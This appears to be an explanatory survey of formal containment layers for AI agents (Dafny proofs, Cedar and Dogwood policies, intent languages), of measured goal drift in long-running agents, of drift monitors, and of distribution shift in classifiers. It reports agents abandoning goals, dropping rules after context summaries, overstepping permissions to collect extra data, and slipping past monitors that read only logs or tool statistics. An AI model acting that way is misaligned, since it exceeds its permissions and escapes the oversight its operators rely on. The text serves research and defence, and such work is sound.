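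The proof holds only while the restriction is in place. If somebody lets the agent edit the final gate too, it can produce 27 programs instead of nine. It can then choose AND for the first gate and OR for the final one, which makes the output on 1, 1, 0, 0 equal to 1.

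## A proved boundary around an AI agent's actions

A language model produces only text. When an agent issues a refund or deletes a file, an ordinary program reads a request in the model's text, known as a tool call, and carries it out. Engineers can verify this program without verifying the model, much as the Simplex design leaves the main controller unverified.

This is attractive because agents take so many steps. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), calculated that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps completes 1,000 steps without an error only about 35% of the time (Mzekandaba, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, 2026). If the errors are independent, the figure is nearer 37%. Garman was introducing AWS Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's rules (Pogorelec, *AWS Greenlight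 uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, 2026).

### Containment verification

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove safety properties of an agent's software while assuming nothing about the model except the form of its requests. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and declare the model as a procedure with no code. The declaration specifies only the type of value the procedure returns, so a proof has to cover every value of that type. That type is a short list of possible actions, such as reading the file at a given path or calling a given tool.

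Moon and Varshney describe the software around the model as a state machine. Its state records which files the agent has read, which tools it has called and how many steps it has taken. Each action moves the machine to a new state and produces an event, which represents the action's effect on the outside world. If an action would break the policy, the machine produces an event with no effect.

The method was applied to PocketFlow, a framework for building agents that is about 100 lines of code. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

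The proof uses two versions of the state machine. The abstract version contains little more than the policy, and Dafny proves that all its events satisfy the policy whatever actions arrive. The detailed version describes how PocketFlow works. Dafny proves that the two versions start in matching states, and that for every step of the detailed version the abstract one has a matching step with the same action. By induction, every run of the detailed version matches a safe run of the abstract one. The resulting theorem is:

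*for every sequence of typed actions, every event that the machine produces satisfies the policy.*

The theorem does not depend on the model's weights, prompt or training, so it still applies if the supplier replaces the model or the agent's goal drifts.

Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs for two PocketFlow agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny completed every proof, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through an agent's program. It then compiled the verified code to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted events.

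The document agent also showed that a specification can pass verification without restricting what the agent reads. The template for the safety properties had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When Claude wrote the properties without access to the agent's code, it used the tool field as a stand-in, so the rule became "every document the agent reads is on the approved list". When Claude had access to the code, it identified the mismatch and left the tool field empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls, and nothing restricted the documents. Both versions passed Dafny and three extra checks meant to catch empty or weak specifications. The second version has the same kind of error as a theorem with impossible assumptions, and Moon and Varshney propose a further check to detect it.

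### What the containment proof leaves out

The theorem covers the agent's real effects only if they all pass through the verified layer. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and the proof assumes it. If the agent can also run Python directly, open files itself or reach the network by another route, the theorem does not cover those effects.

The formal model also leaves out concurrency, timing, side channels and hardware faults. The trusted base includes the Dafny verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into typed actions. If that code parses "do not delete the file" as a request to delete it, the layer will check the wrong action. Bugs in Python or the operating system could let an agent bypass the layer, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the whole system in a sandbox as well. Sandboxes have bugs too, and Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail,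 a Linux kernel flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2026 after it had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the approved actions are. If one approved tool can run any shell command, the agent can use it to delete every file it has access to. *Tether* (2026) addresses this by running an agent's commands in a sandbox and inferring what they do from the processes, files and network calls involved.

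PocketFlow has only four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on larger frameworks such as LangChain, which would need more cases in the proof. Adding those cases would mostly take engineering effort.

### A refund limit that holds for any model

Suppose a shop lets an agent pay refunds of at most $100 per call and $500 per day. Let s be the total that the agent has paid today, and let a be the amount it now requests. The layer pays if

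0 < a ≤ 100 and s + a ≤ 500,

and then replaces s with s + a. Otherwise it refuses and leaves s unchanged. At midnight it sets s back to 0.

No single payment can exceed $100, because the layer checks this directly. The daily limit needs a proof by induction that s always lies between 0 and 500. At the start of the day, s = 0. Suppose that 0 ≤ s ≤ 500 before some request. If the layer refuses the request, s stays the same. If it pays, the new total is s + a, which is at most 500 because the layer checked this before paying, and at least 0 because a is positive. The limit therefore holds after this request and, by the same argument, after every later one.

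An SMT solver can check the step for payments automatically. The engineer asks it for values with

0 ≤ s ≤ 500, 0 < a ≤ 100, s + a ≤ 500, and either s + a > 500 or s + a < 0.

These are linear inequalities, so the question is decidable, and no such values exist.

The proof holds wherever a comes from. Even if the supplier replaced the model between two requests, or an attacker took control of it, the agent could not get approval for more than $500 in a day. But the limit applies per calendar day, so the agent could get approval for $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after.

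Small details of the rule matter. Suppose the engineer forgets the condition 0 < a. After paying $500, the agent could request a refund of −$400, which would reduce s to 100, and then pay out another $400. Even then, s would never exceed 500, but if the payment service ignores negative refunds, customers would have received $900.

The proof also assumes that the layer handles one request at a time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes how a limit can fail when requests overlap. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 limit on total transfers requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the policy counts only completed transfers, it allows all three, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. If the policy counts requested transfers, it refuses the third.

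### How Cedar keeps its policies decidable

A company may have hundreds of such rules, written by different people. Applying them to one request is easy, but working out what they allow in combination, across every possible request, is harder. AWS designed Cedar, a language for access rules, so that a program can always answer such questions.

Each Cedar policy permits or forbids some requests, and the system allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that they left out general loops and any way for a policy to change anything, so the order in which the system evaluates policies doesn't matter. Policies can add and compare whole numbers but can multiply a number only by a constant. Because these numbers have 64 bits, multiplying two variables would still be decidable, but it would probably make the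 solver much slower.

Cutler and colleagues translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver. The difficult part was representing groups that contain other groups. The formulas must state that no team can be inside itself, even indirectly. Otherwise, the solver may report a false counterexample in which team A is inside team B and team B is inside team A. The translator writes this condition separately for each user, team and resource that a policy refers to, because a general formula beginning "for every team" would make the translation undecidable. Any given policy refers to only finitely many of them, so this method rules out the false counterexamples and keeps the question decidable.

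Translating and answering a question took 75 milliseconds on average for the example policies that Cutler and colleagues tested. They also described Cedar in Lean and found nearly two dozen bugs by comparing this description with the real program on random inputs.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of what the analysis can find. A policy that permits refunds only for customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum" can never permit anything, because a customer has only one tier. A policy that permits Gold customers' refunds below $100 has no effect if another forbids their refunds below $500.

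The analysis can also compare an old set of policies with a new one. In one of AWS's examples, a shop excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts. Somebody then adds the condition "and the quantity exceeds 200" to the exclusion. The new rule allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, although its extra condition makes it look stricter. Before the shop puts the new version into use, the analysis shows that it is more permissive. This comparison is a useful check on one kind of system change, a change to the rules.

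AWS's AgentCore service uses Cedar to check agents' tool calls. AgentCore's policy feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for its agent sandbox, OpenShell, partly because comparing Cedar policies is decidable, as Raman explains in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026).

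### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can express the $100 limit but cannot add up the day's refunds. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier actions. A Dogwood rule can require an approval before a payment or limit a running total. But InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis does not support these rules. AWS can still enforce them on each request, but its tools can't determine what they allow across every possible sequence of actions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

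For the refund agent, one could instead keep the counter in a small verified program and pass s to Cedar with each request. Cedar can then analyse the daily limit as a linear inequality between two numbers. The induction proof covers the program that updates the counter.

What a rule limits depends on the scope of its counter as well as its formula. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* contains a rule much like the shop's daily limit, but its running total covers only one session. The program that calls the service chooses the session's identifier, so it can reset the total by starting a new session. If the shop starts a session for each customer, a limit of $500 per day becomes $500 per customer.

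Changing the rules can also reset the total. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that adding or updating any rule about earlier actions ends the open sessions, and new sessions begin with an empty history. An agent that has paid $500 by noon could then pay another $500 that afternoon. An engineer would have to keep the counter outside the session to guarantee the shop's daily limit.

### Intent-driven computing

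Containment verification has to assume that an agent cannot bypass the containment layer. In *Intent-Driven Computing*, McCann (2026) tries to remove this assumption by restricting the programming language. Programs in this language can do any calculation but have no commands for sending email, writing files or making payments. They can only produce an "intent", a finite piece of data that describes a proposed action and its target. A separate interpreter checks the intent against the policy and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. The interpreter records each decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

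By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever propose a forbidden payment. But the interpreter only has to check whether each proposed payment is forbidden, which it can do by reading the data. McCann proved 454 theorems in Rocq, including that no action in the formal model can take place without an "allow" decision. The approach resembles the small reporting language for sales records, except that calculations are unrestricted and the interpreter checks each action when the program proposes it.

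McCann also tested a refund agent on 200 simulated requests. The agent produced 847 intents, of which the interpreter allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. He then replayed the recorded intents with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, and found that the new policy would have allowed 89 of the 312 denied intents. Replaying intents tests a new policy without running the agent again, but it assumes that the agent would have proposed the same actions under that policy. An agent that learns larger refunds succeed may start to propose more of them.

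McCann's design gives a stronger reason than containment verification does to believe that every effect passes through the check, because the language provides no other way to produce one. But programmers must use this language, and the guarantee still depends on the runtime, the operating system and the hardware, any of which could have a bug that lets a program act without permission.

### When every refund passes and none is deserved

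Suppose the shop's agent used to ask for a photo of the broken item, but after some weeks it stops asking and pays $90 to anybody who complains. Each refund is below $100. The layer allows the first five, which total $450, and refuses the sixth because it would bring the total to $540. The proof is still correct, and the agent has broken no rule. The agent's goal has drifted, but the layer cannot detect this because the rule has no term for whether a refund is deserved.

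The shop could add a rule that the agent may pay only after the warehouse has scanned the returned item. This would stop many undeserved refunds, provided the agent cannot edit the warehouse's records. If the rule only required the agent to fill in a reason for the refund, the agent could write "damaged" every time. AWS makes a similar distinction in its discount example, where the customer's tier comes from a sign-in token that the model cannot alter, while the model supplies the order quantity.

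Even the warehouse scan may not settle the matter, because it shows that a broken vase came back but not whether the courier or the customer broke it. So the problem is partly that a specification is missing and partly that the shop lacks facts it needs.

The table lists some rules a layer can enforce and related questions they leave open. The transfer and Social Security rules come from AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

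| Rule | What the layer checks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A refund is at most $100 | Amount | Did the customer deserve it? |
| Invoices go only to the customer's registered address | Destination | Is the invoice correct? |
| A transfer requires an identity check on the same account in the last 15 minutes | Order of actions | Did the check identify the right person? |
| The agent sends nothing to outsiders after opening a confidential file | Order of actions | Were its earlier messages truthful? |
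| The agent may not file a report if a classifier's confidence that it contains a Social Security number is 0.2 or more | A classifier's score | Did the classifier miss a number? |

Rules about actions, amounts, destinations and order can generally be proved when the layer has reliable data about them. Checking for truthfulness or good judgement requires a person or program to interpret what the agent wrote. A classifier can help, as in the last row, but then the theorem covers only the classifier's score. If people start to write the numbers in a new format, the classifier misses more of them even though the theorem still holds.

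AWS accepts this limit. In its example, the translation tool sets aside a bank's rule that agents should "exercise sound professional judgment" because the rule names no action to check. AWS recommends handling such requirements through the agent's instructions, evaluations and training.

### How much damage the limits prevent

A critic could object that the layer leaves out the rules that matter most. Customers want a shop's agent to be fair and honest, and the layer guarantees neither. McCann acknowledges that an agent can carry out a harmful plan if the policy allows each step.

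Moon and Varshney reply that the most serious failures involve actions that a layer can block. An agent that steals a model's weights, empties a bank account or deletes a database has to act on the outside world. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of a verified program that allows only one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price. A company using it can work out the most it could lose, whatever an attacker persuades the model to do.

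This is a good reply where the harm can be counted, as with money or deleted records. The drifting refund agent costs the shop at most $450 a day instead of an unlimited amount, which gives the shop time to notice. But if nobody notices for a year, the shop could lose about $164,000. Honest customers can also lose out, because once the agent has paid five undeserved refunds, only $50 remains for the day, and the layer will refuse a customer who is owed $80.

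The reply is weaker where one permitted action can do great harm. A limit of 20 emails a day does not help if the first one gives a patient dangerous advice. An agent with permission to change a company's code can insert a backdoor without touching a forbidden file. A correct theorem about the layer still holds when the model becomes more capable, but the model may be able to do more harm with the actions the layer permits.

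A company can reduce this risk by letting the agent take reversible actions freely and requiring a person's approval for irreversible ones. AWS warns that people who approve too many requests may stop paying attention. Reviewers also need more information than the layer has, because a person who sees only "refund, $90, damaged item" can't tell whether the refund is deserved either.

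## Goal drift in long-running agents

For the invented refund agent that stopped asking for photos, the proved limit on payments could only cap the damage. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often real language-model agents depart from their goals during long runs. Older models drifted easily under pressure. Newer ones mostly stay on task, but they can still stop following a rule or copy bad behavior from the text in their context.

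### Trading stocks under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. Each agent had a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and traded for 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year. It also received news articles and emails that contained arguments for the opposite goal, maximising profit, but no orders to switch.

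The drift score compares the agent's purchases under pressure with its purchases in a run without pressure. If the agent spends 80% of its budget on low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. The maximum score is 1.

All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted. When the prompt simply stated a goal of profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A stronger prompt, with profit as the agent's "one and only goal", sharply reduced drift.

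In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its goal almost perfectly even after 64 steps, which took up more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The agents more often erred by failing to sell their old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

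The length of the text alone explains little of this. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random sentences, drift rose as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that models imitate their own past behaviour, although the statistical support is weak. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports a similar pattern from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that collapsed, with no clear link to how full its context was. (The context is the text that the model can take into account at one time.)

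In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models. Unlike GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But several continued in the wrong direction when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients, most models recovered after taking over, so the effect depends on the setting.

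If a company upgrades an agent in the middle of a job, the new model may continue the old model's drift because it inherits the history, even if it does better in every test. An agent can also stick to a goal for too long. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the original goal.

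### Rules that disappear

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents would keep following a rule over 12 tasks in a row. In one test, the rule was to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of repeating the check before sensitive operations. Comments in the code argued that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at the start but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

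The agent disobeyed a legitimate instruction because of comments that anybody with access to the code could have written, even if some owners might welcome its insistence on security. Drift can also make an agent less cautious. In another test, Grok Code Fast 1 stopped anonymising personal data after reading comments that the full data were more useful.

An agent can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. When a long run fills the context, the software around the model replaces older text with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how this affects standing rules such as "never send email outside the company". Across seven models, no agent broke a rule while the full text was visible. After a single summary, agents broke the rules in 30% of the tests. In the tests where Chen checked the summaries, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept,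 but they broke 38% of those it had omitted.

The loss mainly affected rules specific to one company, and violations of these rose by 50 percentage points. Violations rose by 6 points for general safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not deleting a production database. Copying the rule back into the context after each summary reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens.

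The program that copies the rule back is ordinary software, so engineers could prove that the context contains the exact rule after every summary. The proof would not show that the model obeys the rule. The only evidence for that is the measured violation rate. Chen found no violations in a larger test of five models, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, moved the agent's whole plan into a separate program. In a puzzle game, agents with this program never abandoned the plan, while agents without it departed from the plan at every step that could be scored. The evidence is weak because there were only three runs per condition, no agent completed a level, and the agents without the program never saw the plan Arjmandi scored them against.

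### Hours of work on one goal

The longest runs with current models are more reassuring. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built 3D computer games from scratch. A typical build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours and about 700 to 1,070 tool calls, depending on the model. A language model then judged whether a sample of operations from each quarter of the run still served the task. For GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, 96% to 100% of the sampled operations did. On the largest games, Kimi K3's score rose from 84.5% in the first quarter to 96.2% in the last, whereas gradual drift would have lowered it.

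These agents also worked from summaries of their earlier context, but they kept their goal, whereas Chen's agents lost their rules. A likely reason is that a summary is meant to help the agent continue its task, so it includes the task and omits rules that seem irrelevant to the next step. In Sifakis's terms, the agent still knows its transient goal, to empty the mailbox, but not its invariant goal, to keep every message from a customer. The few real violations that Bai and colleagues found fit the same pattern. Agents broke instructions about how to work, for example by starting to write code when their instructions called only for a plan.

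Drift is also hard to define. In the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% by the last quarter. Nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal, often because the plan had been extended with approval. A monitor that compared the agent with its first plan would have raised a false alarm. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers have no standard criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities in response to new intelligence.

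Some violations happen too early to be drift in this sense. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks with a tempting shortcut they had no permission to use. For example, an agent asked to draft an email might search a manager's mailbox for extra details. Models that completed more than 90% of the tasks overstepped their permissions in 43% to 61% of runs, although nobody was attacking them. They mostly did so early, by collecting too much data. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

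### Two runs with the same record

A trading agent is easy to check for drift because its log shows every purchase. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where an agent's record lacks the fact needed to check for drift.

Suppose a coding agent has to update a company's payment service. It addresses the service by a deployment alias, a name that another system translates into a destination. In one run the alias points to the payment service, and in another it points to the payroll service. The agent sends the same commands and receives the same responses in both runs, so the two records are identical even though only the first run did what the company wanted.

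If an agent's goals drift in one run but not in another, and both runs leave the same record, a monitor that reads only that record must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors does not help if they all read the same record.

The gap exists because both runs give the monitor the same record, not because of undecidability. The proof does not assume that the monitor is a computer program, so even an imaginary machine that could solve the halting problem would give the same answer for both runs. More computing power would therefore not help. As with the two patients whose scans were identical, the monitor needs a fact from outside the record. A very simple program could tell the runs apart if it also received the authenticated identity of the service that was updated.

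Li and colleagues also state that extra information is enough exactly when any two possible runs that share both the record and the extra information deserve the same verdict. The time of the update, for example, would not be enough if two runs with the same record but different correct verdicts could happen at the same time.

The argument applies only where such a pair of runs exists, and Li and colleagues accept that this must be shown for each deployment. In the stock-trading simulation, the log and a list of the companies' emissions are enough to calculate the drift score. The alias example is a slightly odd case of drift, because the agent's behaviour need not change.

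The refund agent is a more natural example. Suppose it used to pay half of all claims for broken vases and now pays nearly all of them. It may be checking claims less carefully, or the courier may be breaking more vases. A record of only the customers' messages and the payments could be the same in both cases. Only an inspection of the vases or the courier's reports could show which explanation is right.

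The paper's title refers to human judgment, but the proof does not require a human. A machine can supply the authenticated identity of a service, and Li and colleagues agree that such checks can be automated. Their case for human judgment rests on a separate claim that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and change the goals of systems that serve them. That claim does not follow from the argument about records.

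### Will the agent keep its goal forever?

Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can determine, for every system in a broad class, whether that system will keep its goal forever. For every program M, the class includes an agent that runs M in the background and changes its goal if M halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether such an agent will change its goal would therefore solve the halting problem.

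An authenticated identity would not help here, because the question is undecidable even though the proof assumes a complete description of the agent and a fixed environment. The remedies are the same as for agent-written scripts, but a time limit helps less. The agents in the proof are deterministic, so engineers can check any fixed number of steps by simulating them, but a deployed agent receives emails and search results that nobody can list in advance.

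### How far apart can the checks be?

Li and colleagues conclude that someone or something has to check the agent while it works, using information from outside its record. They also derive a formula for how often to check.

An agent's work can be divided into steps, such as one cycle of editing code, testing it and fixing what failed. If each step has a probability of at least p of being correct, given that all earlier steps were correct, then the probability that L steps in a row are all correct is at least pᴸ. The steps do not have to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account.

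The designer chooses a target τ for this probability and requires pᴸ ≥ τ. Taking logarithms gives L ln p ≥ ln τ. Since ln p is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so L can be at most ln τ / ln p. The largest whole number of steps between checks is therefore

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the fraction is 13.5, so L* = 13. The probability that all 13 steps are correct is at least 0.513, whereas for 14 steps the guarantee falls to 0.488.

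A target of one half may seem low, but it applies before any repairs. Suppose each check finds and repairs an existing error with probability q = 0.99 and never damages correct work. The probability that an error remains after a check is then at most

(1 − 0.513) × (1 − 0.99) = 0.00487.

A task of 100 steps needs eight checks, including one at the end. The probability that at least one of them leaves an error is at most

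1 − (1 − 0.00487)⁸ = 3.83%.

Without any checks, the guaranteed probability that all 100 steps are correct would be only 0.6%.

The same formula gives a bound of just 0.994% for a single check at the end. This lower figure does not show that fewer checks are better, because the 3.83% counts every failed check, even if a later one repairs the error. The single-check calculation also assumes that a reviewer can repair 100 steps of mistakes as reliably as 13. That assumption is doubtful, and repair is impossible if the agent deleted the only copy of a database at step 20. Li and colleagues therefore recommend an additional check before any serious irreversible action.

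The result depends heavily on p and q. The table keeps the checks 13 steps apart and changes only these two numbers.

| p: a step is correct | q: a check repairs an error | Bound on the risk over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 3.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 5.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 46% |

The quality of the checks matters most here, and 0.99 is optimistic for a human reviewer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people who check AI output sometimes miss errors and sometimes introduce errors into correct work. The formula does not account for the second kind of mistake.

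The value of p is also difficult to establish. Even 59 independent test steps without an error would support p ≥ 0.95 with only 95% confidence. Somebody also has to judge whether each step was correct, and in cases like the deployment alias this again requires information from outside the record. If the supplier updates the model, the engineers have to measure p again.

The most serious problem is that p can drift during a run. GPT-5 mini followed the rule about login checks in its first tasks but had broken it in every run by the ninth task. An engineer who tested only the first few tasks might have estimated p at 0.99. With τ = 0.5, the formula would allow 68 steps between checks, so the first check would come long after the agent had stopped following the rule. The formula is correct only if p is a lower bound for every step in the segment.

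### What monitors of tool use detect

Outside checks take substantial resources, so several researchers have proposed programs that continuously monitor an agent's behaviour for drift. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes one called RiskGate, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the agent's recent tool calls and transaction outcomes with those from a reference period.

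Suppose 50% of the refund agent's tool calls used to look up orders, 30% asked for photos and 20% paid refunds. Now the shares are 60%, 0% and 40%. For each tool, the monitor multiplies the new share by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and adds up the results. A tool that the agent no longer uses contributes zero:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.39.

If nothing had changed, the total would be 0. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

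RiskGate also checks for suspicious sequences, such as five transfers of $4,800 to the same account that each look normal alone. Another test compares how the system treats one group of customers with how it treats everyone else. Both tests usefully supplement fixed limits on actions, which would allow each of the five transfers. But a change in the statistics is not the same as a change in the goal, as the refund agent shows.

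| What the refund agent does | Tool-use statistics | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Stops asking for photos | Change clearly | Read the log |
| Asks for photos but ignores them | No change | Compare the photos with the decisions |
| Pays more refunds because the courier breaks more vases | Change, although the agent has not drifted | Get the courier's damage reports |
| Pays undeserved refunds from the first day | No change, because the reference period includes them | Audit the reference period |

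The last case is a realistic concern, because the agents that Cao and colleagues tested mostly overstepped their permissions early. Marín and Chaudhary say that RiskGate's measures may not cover an agent that learned the wrong goal in training or one that behaves well to hide a different goal. They have not yet published a quantitative test of the system.

Much of the other evidence for such monitors comes from simulations. Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a stability index that combines 12 measures, including which tools agents use and in what order. In 847 simulated workflows, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate was 87.3% for stable systems but 50.6% for those that had drifted. These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions and do not show how often real agents drift. Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless cite them to support their claim that an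 agent without adaptive monitoring will cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose monitoring the agent's written reasoning as well, because its reasons may change while its answers stay the same. They simulated 17 agents and found that a common way of setting the alarm threshold wrongly flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents whose behaviour had not changed. This happened because the sample sizes used to set the threshold differed from those used in operation. Correcting the mismatch removed the false alarms in the simulation, but real reasoning may vary in ways that the simulation did not include.

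An operator can still move the next outside check earlier when a monitor raises an alarm. But a lack of alarms is a poor reason to postpone a check, because an agent that asks for every photo and ignores them all may never set one off.

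## A deployed classifier whose data change

An agent drifts when its behaviour changes, but an image classifier can become less accurate while still giving the same answer to the same image as when engineers approved it. This can happen when a hospital buys a new camera, treats different patients or follows a new definition of the disease.

*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy networks lose on images from a new source. One of the networks outlines polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, in colonoscopy images. An outline counts as correct if its overlap with the true outline is more than half of the total area the two cover. The network got 87% right on new images from the same source as its training images, but 33% on the hardest of three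 collections from other sources.

| Task | Correct, familiar source | Correct, other sources | Best shift detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise animals in camera-trap photos | 91% | 31% | 0.89 |
| Recognise objects in new surroundings | 94% | 24–27% | 0.90 |
| Recognise office objects with another camera | 39% | 5% | 0.89 |
| Recognise objects in another style of picture | 40% | 11–30% | 0.61 |
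| Outline polyps | 87% | 33–74% | 0.75 |

The last column gives scores for programs that try to detect shifted images. Each score is the average of the share of shifted images that the program flags and the share of ordinary images that it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

Hospitals have seen gaps similar to those in the benchmarks in products they use. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One measure of such a model is the probability that it gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues reported 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. That gap is between settings, but the same hospital also saw a change over time. In April 2020 it switched the model off because the arrival of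 COVID-19 patients had led to too many false alerts.

### Why the proof stays true but stops helping

Suppose an engineer has proved local robustness for the polyp network around a thousand images, and the hospital then buys a new endoscope. The proofs are still correct, but they do not cover images from the new endoscope.

More generally, a proof that a property holds for every input in a region guarantees the property only for cases that fall in that region. If the share of cases in the region drops from 95% in January to 40% in June, the guaranteed share drops with it. The theorem contains no term for how often such inputs arrive.

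A proof can also lose its value while every input stays inside the region. Suppose a new medical guideline tells doctors to remove a kind of small, flat growth that they used to ignore. The images look the same, and the network still ignores these growths as reliably as before, but ignoring them is now a mistake.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when only the inputs change, and concept shift when the relation between the inputs and the correct answers changes.

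### Estimating accuracy from the share of strange images

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested six detectors of shifted images. One uses the network's confidence in its answer, and another measures how far an image lies from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. No detector was best in every test. One detector, which models how likely each image is, scored 0.89 on office objects but only 0.52 on objects in new surroundings.

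Their method uses the detector's error rates to correct its count. Suppose the detector flags 90% of shifted images, but also 20% of ordinary ones, and this week it flags 34% of all images. If s is the true share of shifted images, then

0.34 = 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s),

which gives s = 0.2. The method then combines the accuracies from earlier labelled tests. If the shifted images resemble the worst outside collection, the network's current accuracy is about

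0.8 × 87% + 0.2 × 33% = 76%.

If they resemble the easiest collection, where the network got 74% right, the answer is 84% instead. The count of flagged images doesn't show which figure to use.

In simulated deployments, the estimates were usually within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. They were no better than the original test result when shifts were rare, but often ten times closer to the truth when shifts were common. In most simulations, each batch of images was either entirely ordinary or entirely shifted, and the errors were much larger for mixed batches.

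*Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction* (2025) found that the best alarm threshold for one type of shift may not suit another. It instead predicts the size of the network's error. On a polyp benchmark, the prediction was off by 5% on average.

Even rough cost estimates can help a hospital decide when to stop relying on a network. In an illustrative calculation by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, an examination costs $635, a missed polyp adds $6,100, and having a doctor check every case costs about $1,925 per patient. At these prices, an unsupervised network is worth using only while it fails in fewer than 21% of cases. In the simulation, the network passed this break-even point when about 40% of the images were shifted. A system that sent flagged images to a doctor remained cheaper than having a doctor check every case until about 90% of the images were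 shifted.

All these estimates reuse accuracies from old labelled images. If the relation between images and answers has changed, those accuracies are out of date, but the method will still use them.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

In a simple example, a blood test result is high for half of all patients and low for the rest. A classifier answers "ill" when the result is high.

In the first world, 90% of patients with a high result are ill, as are 10% of those with a low result, so the classifier is right 90% of the time. In the second world, a new strain of the disease has made the test useless. Half of the patients in each group are ill, so the classifier is right 50% of the time.

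Both worlds have the same total number of ill patients and the same proportions of high and low results. The classifier computes its answers from the results, so the proportions of its answers are the same too. A monitor that reads only the results and the answers therefore has the same chance of raising an alarm in either world. If its false-alarm rate in the first world is 1%, it has a 1% chance of detecting the disaster in the second.

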